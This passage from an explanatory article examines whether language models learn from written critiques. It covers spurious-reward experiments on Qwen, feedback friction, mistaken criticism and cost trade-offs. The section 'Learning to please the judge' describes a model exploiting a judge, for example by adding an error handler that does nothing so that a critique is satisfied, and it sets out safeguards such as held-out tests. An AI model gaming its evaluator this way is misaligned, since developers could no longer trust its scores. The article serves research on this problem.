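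| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

If researchers had tested a new kind of written feedback on this model without comparing it to the coin toss, a 20-point gain would have looked like a success.

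Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although nothing ran the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised it by 15 points. A later post by the same group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a meaningless prompt gave a 19.4% improvement over Qwen's default prompt without training.

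Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the coin toss, or got worse. Researchers disagree about why Qwen gained.

Shao and colleagues suggested that the gain from random rewards comes from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a round of updates can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but the limit gives likely tokens more room to rise, so training could strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers switched clipping off, the gain was no longer consistent, with some runs improving and others getting worse. They first offered this as a hypothesis, but in the February 2026 revision they present it as the explanation and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

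Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test problems during its earlier training. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, despite not having the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer collection, Qwen completed none of the problems. Wu and colleagues then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards steadily improved its performance and random ones gave no reliable improvement. They also found that the official chat format had lowered the model's MATH-500 score before reinforcement learning, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account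 by tracing the effect of spurious rewards to particular layers of the network.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal. It makes a model's output more predictable, but that alone doesn't make it more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so they doubt that contamination explains everything. In their account, random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded. They cite a dissenting study by Oertell and colleagues, who saw no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation.

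Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested how much depends on the learner. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on selected, higher-quality text. They recorded answers from each version, assigned them random rewards, and trained both versions on the same recorded answers.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best of 16 runs |
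|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers cannot be the only cause. Mao and colleagues also saw gains on synthetic problems, which suggests that contamination is not the only cause either. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. One model's score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but barely changed without it.

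The best runs are much better than the average, and choosing the best of 16 by accuracy reintroduces up to 4 bits of information about correctness. The gap between the best runs and the average also helps reconcile these results with those of Wu and colleagues, who described training on random rewards as highly unstable, since a method that is unreliable on average can still occasionally produce a large gain.

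Critiques may still be useful, but these experiments show that a study of written feedback needs a condition with worthless feedback, several runs of each condition, and more than one family of models.

### An experiment with four conditions

A decisive experiment would use one learner and one evaluator and change only the feedback that passes between them. GRPO can't read comments, so comparing GRPO with SDPO changes the algorithm as well as the feedback. A learner that receives feedback in its prompt can take part in all four of these conditions:

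- Full critique: the learner receives a score and an account of what went wrong and how to fix it.
- Score only: the evaluator writes the same critique, but the learner receives only the score.
- Borrowed critique: the learner receives its own score, with a critique of another attempt that earned the same score.
- Score and location: the learner receives the score and the position of the first error.

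The evaluator writes a full critique in every condition so that each score reflects the same amount of thought. Attempts, computing and training time also stay equal, and the final test uses new problems.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Full critique is no better than score only | The learner gained nothing from the words |
| Score and location is as good as full critique | Finding the error was the hard part, so scores for each step might be enough |
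| Full critique is better than score and location | The cause of the error or its correction matters |
| Borrowed critique is as good as full critique | The benefit came from general advice or extra text |
| Borrowed critique is worse than score only | The learner follows comments even when they don't apply |

The first result could occur because the comments contained nothing useful or because the learner failed to use them. Giving the same comments to a more capable reader would help distinguish these causes.

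A borrowed critique written about another attempt at the same problem may reveal part of the solution, while one from a different problem can offer only general advice. If only the same-problem critique works as well as the learner's own, the evaluator is probably supplying answers.

Several studies have run parts of this experiment. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared critiques with a bare verdict. A model tried to solve a problem and, if it failed, received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. With critiques from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" On GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points more than with the bare verdict.

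The AIME set has 30 problems, so 26.7 points corresponds to eight of them. The critic also had the correct answers and full solutions. A filter hid the final answer but left the intermediate steps, so the critic could pass on much of a solution. The experiment shows that a well-informed critique helps more than a verdict, but not how much of that benefit comes from diagnosing errors rather than from revealing solution steps.

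Song and colleagues made a similar comparison for training. Accuracy fell when they replaced critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The shuffled comments in Feedback Descent were borrowed critiques, and on average they did worse than no feedback. In 2023, Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that language models were poor at finding errors in reasoning but could correct them when told where they were. These results suggest that both the content of a comment and the error location it identifies matter. But the studies used different learners, evaluators and tasks, so subtracting one result from another can't show how much each contributes.

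### When a critique pays for itself

Critiques can save attempts and still cost more than they save. If a method with critiques needs k times fewer evaluations, and a critique costs c times as much as an evaluation, the critiques pay when

(1 + c) / k < 1, or c < k − 1

REINVENT needed 3.8 times as many docking calls as Feedback Descent, so Feedback Descent is cheaper if each critique costs less than 2.8 times as much as a docking call. For example, if a docking call costs 1 cent, REINVENT would spend $38 on 3,800 calls. Feedback Descent would spend $10 on 1,000 calls, which leaves $28 for critiques, or 2.8 cents each with one critique per call.

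This assumes that proposing a molecule costs the same in both methods. If a language model's proposals cost 2 cents each and REINVENT's cost almost nothing, the language model's proposals use up $20 of the remaining $28, which leaves at most 0.8 cents for each critique. A count of docking calls doesn't include the cost of proposals.

Critiques are most useful when attempts are expensive. If one run of a research agent costs $2 and a critique of it costs 10 cents, critiques save money once they reduce the number of runs by about 5%. If a short mathematics answer costs a tenth of a cent and a critique costs 1 cent, they have to reduce the number of answers by a factor of more than 11. This difference supports Stanford AI Lab's practical argument for long tasks with detailed logs, and explains why a developer might reasonably ignore written feedback on short tasks.

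The saving also depends on the accuracy the developer wants. In the biology runs, SDPO was far ahead of the usual GRPO after one hour but did not reach GRPO's final accuracy within five hours, so a developer aiming for that accuracy would have saved nothing, even if the feedback were free.

### Correct feedback that models do not use

A critique can be accurate and still fail to change the next answer. Jiang and colleagues call this feedback friction. For each task, they estimated the accuracy of an ideal model that made full use of its feedback. After ten attempts, even the best models were 15 to 25 points below this target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off.

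Another model classified the problems on four tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its extended reasoning mode, still got wrong after feedback. It attributed 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on the task, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Poor feedback accounted for most of the rest. Two people checked samples of the classifications and agreed with 96% of them.

Some models did not even use the verdict. On a question with four options, a model that is told its answer is wrong can try a new option each time and will be right by the fourth attempt, but these models often returned to the same one or two.

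Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of the failures but did not find one. Models that were more confident in their first answers were not clearly worse at correcting them, and neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained the failures. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, which counts in sixteens, was much harder than the other tasks, and no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. Both Claude models came close to 100% on ordinary five-digit multiplication.

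Making the answers more random helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, though accuracy stayed below the target. This remedy uses only the earlier verdicts, so some of the unused information was simply whether each attempt had failed, which is a single bit. SDPO's results on very hard programming questions suggest that training on the feedback may also help.

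Friction may not be a fixed property of language models, since the models in this study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier and newer ones may use feedback better. The models also received criticism only after wrong answers, so a model that accepted every criticism would have looked ideal. Outside the experiment, some resistance is useful because critics make mistakes.

### Criticism that is wrong

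Mistaken criticism is a particular danger when a model reviews its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes made their answers worse.

Suppose, for example, that a critic's feedback leads the model to correct half of its wrong answers but also to abandon a fifth of its right ones.

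| Correct before criticism | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| 90% | 5% | 18% | 77% |

The same critic helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one. If a reliable test rejected every harmful revision, the weaker model would reach 80% and the stronger one 95%.

Later work has weakened the 2023 conclusion without overturning it. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. The trained models need no outside help when they revise an answer, but their training relied on a reward for correct answers. Karlekar and colleagues present a stronger challenge. They found that a small model improved greatly at mathematics by comparing its own answers, without being given correct answers or outside scores. Their method used many comparisons rather than one review,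 so occasional misjudgements could cancel out. Jiang and colleagues describe a consensus that models can improve when they receive accurate outside feedback.

Outside critics can also be wrong, and a confident explanation may be more persuasive than a bare score. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which feedback misled models. Methods that learn from critiques usually assume that the critiques are not misleading on average. The proof for HELiX requires unbiased feedback, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that a model with the feedback does at least as well as one without it.

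A reward can catch some bad advice during training, as in Song and colleagues' self-distillation. Where no checker exists, the developer can require evidence that a program can test. For example, a reviewer who claims that code crashes can supply an input that crashes it. Vaguer complaints, such as that an argument lacks depth, are harder to check this way.

### Learning to please the judge

A judge that is accurate at first can become unreliable during training, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the judge approves every success and 5% of the failures. Approved failures then make up 4.5% of all attempts, so about 31% of the approved attempts are failures. A judge that instead rejected every failure and 5% of the successes would approve 9.5% of attempts, all of them successes.

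Training reinforces behaviour the judge approves, so behaviour approved by mistake can become more common. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) studies agents that follow instructions and receive rewards from vision-language models, which judge images as well as text. Rewarding behaviour that missed the goal lowered the agents' final scores more than failing to reward successes did. A modified reward called BIMI greatly reduced the share of mistaken rewards. All the rewards in the study were still numbers, so it is evidence about flawed judges in general, not about written critiques in particular.

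Critiques could make this problem worse by showing the learner what the judge looks for. A programming model can't infer much from a score of 0.6 about how to raise it. But if the critique is "no error handling", the model can add a block that catches every error and does nothing about it. If the judge accepts this, the detailed feedback has helped the model find the loophole sooner. In theory, good directions lead Feedback Descent quickly to a high score, but that doesn't guarantee that the score measures the right thing.

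One safeguard is to hide part of the evaluation from the learner. The SDPO programming experiments used only half of each question's tests during training, so a program that passed by exploiting those tests could still fail the final evaluation. For essays or drawings, a second judge can rate samples without giving the learner feedback. If the first judge's ratings keep rising while the second's stay flat, the learner is probably exploiting the first judge, though two judges built on similar models may share a weakness. Jiang and colleagues used only tasks with definite answers, partly out of concern about reward hacking with a language model judge.

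### Why a score remains

Most of these safeguards depend on judging whether a new version is better than the old one, and a list of faults doesn't settle that. If two cakes each receive three complaints, the baker still has to decide which recipe to keep.

Most methods that learn from comments therefore also use a simpler signal, such as the preferences in Feedback Descent or the task scores in GEPA. Even SDPO, whose basic update contains no reward, relies on a checker to find successful answers. Luo and colleagues' method learns from comments alone, but the user still has to know which comments are favourable.

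These methods can use detailed comments to suggest a change and a pass-or-fail score to check whether it worked, because suggesting a good change takes much more information than confirming it. For example, a message that contains a telephone number can save billions of guesses. Dialling the number provides at most one bit of information, whether the right person answers, but that is enough to check the message.

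Scores can also be averaged, so a developer with a hundred ratings for each of two customer-service prompts can estimate which prompt works better and how uncertain that estimate is.

But a score based on too few examples can also mislead the developer. On 30 questions, the score of a prompt with a true accuracy of 60% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 9 points. If a developer tests 16 such prompts and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear about 16 points better than it is, on average. Methods that keep the highest-scoring revision face this problem each time they choose, so a fair estimate of the result requires questions that weren't used to make the choice.
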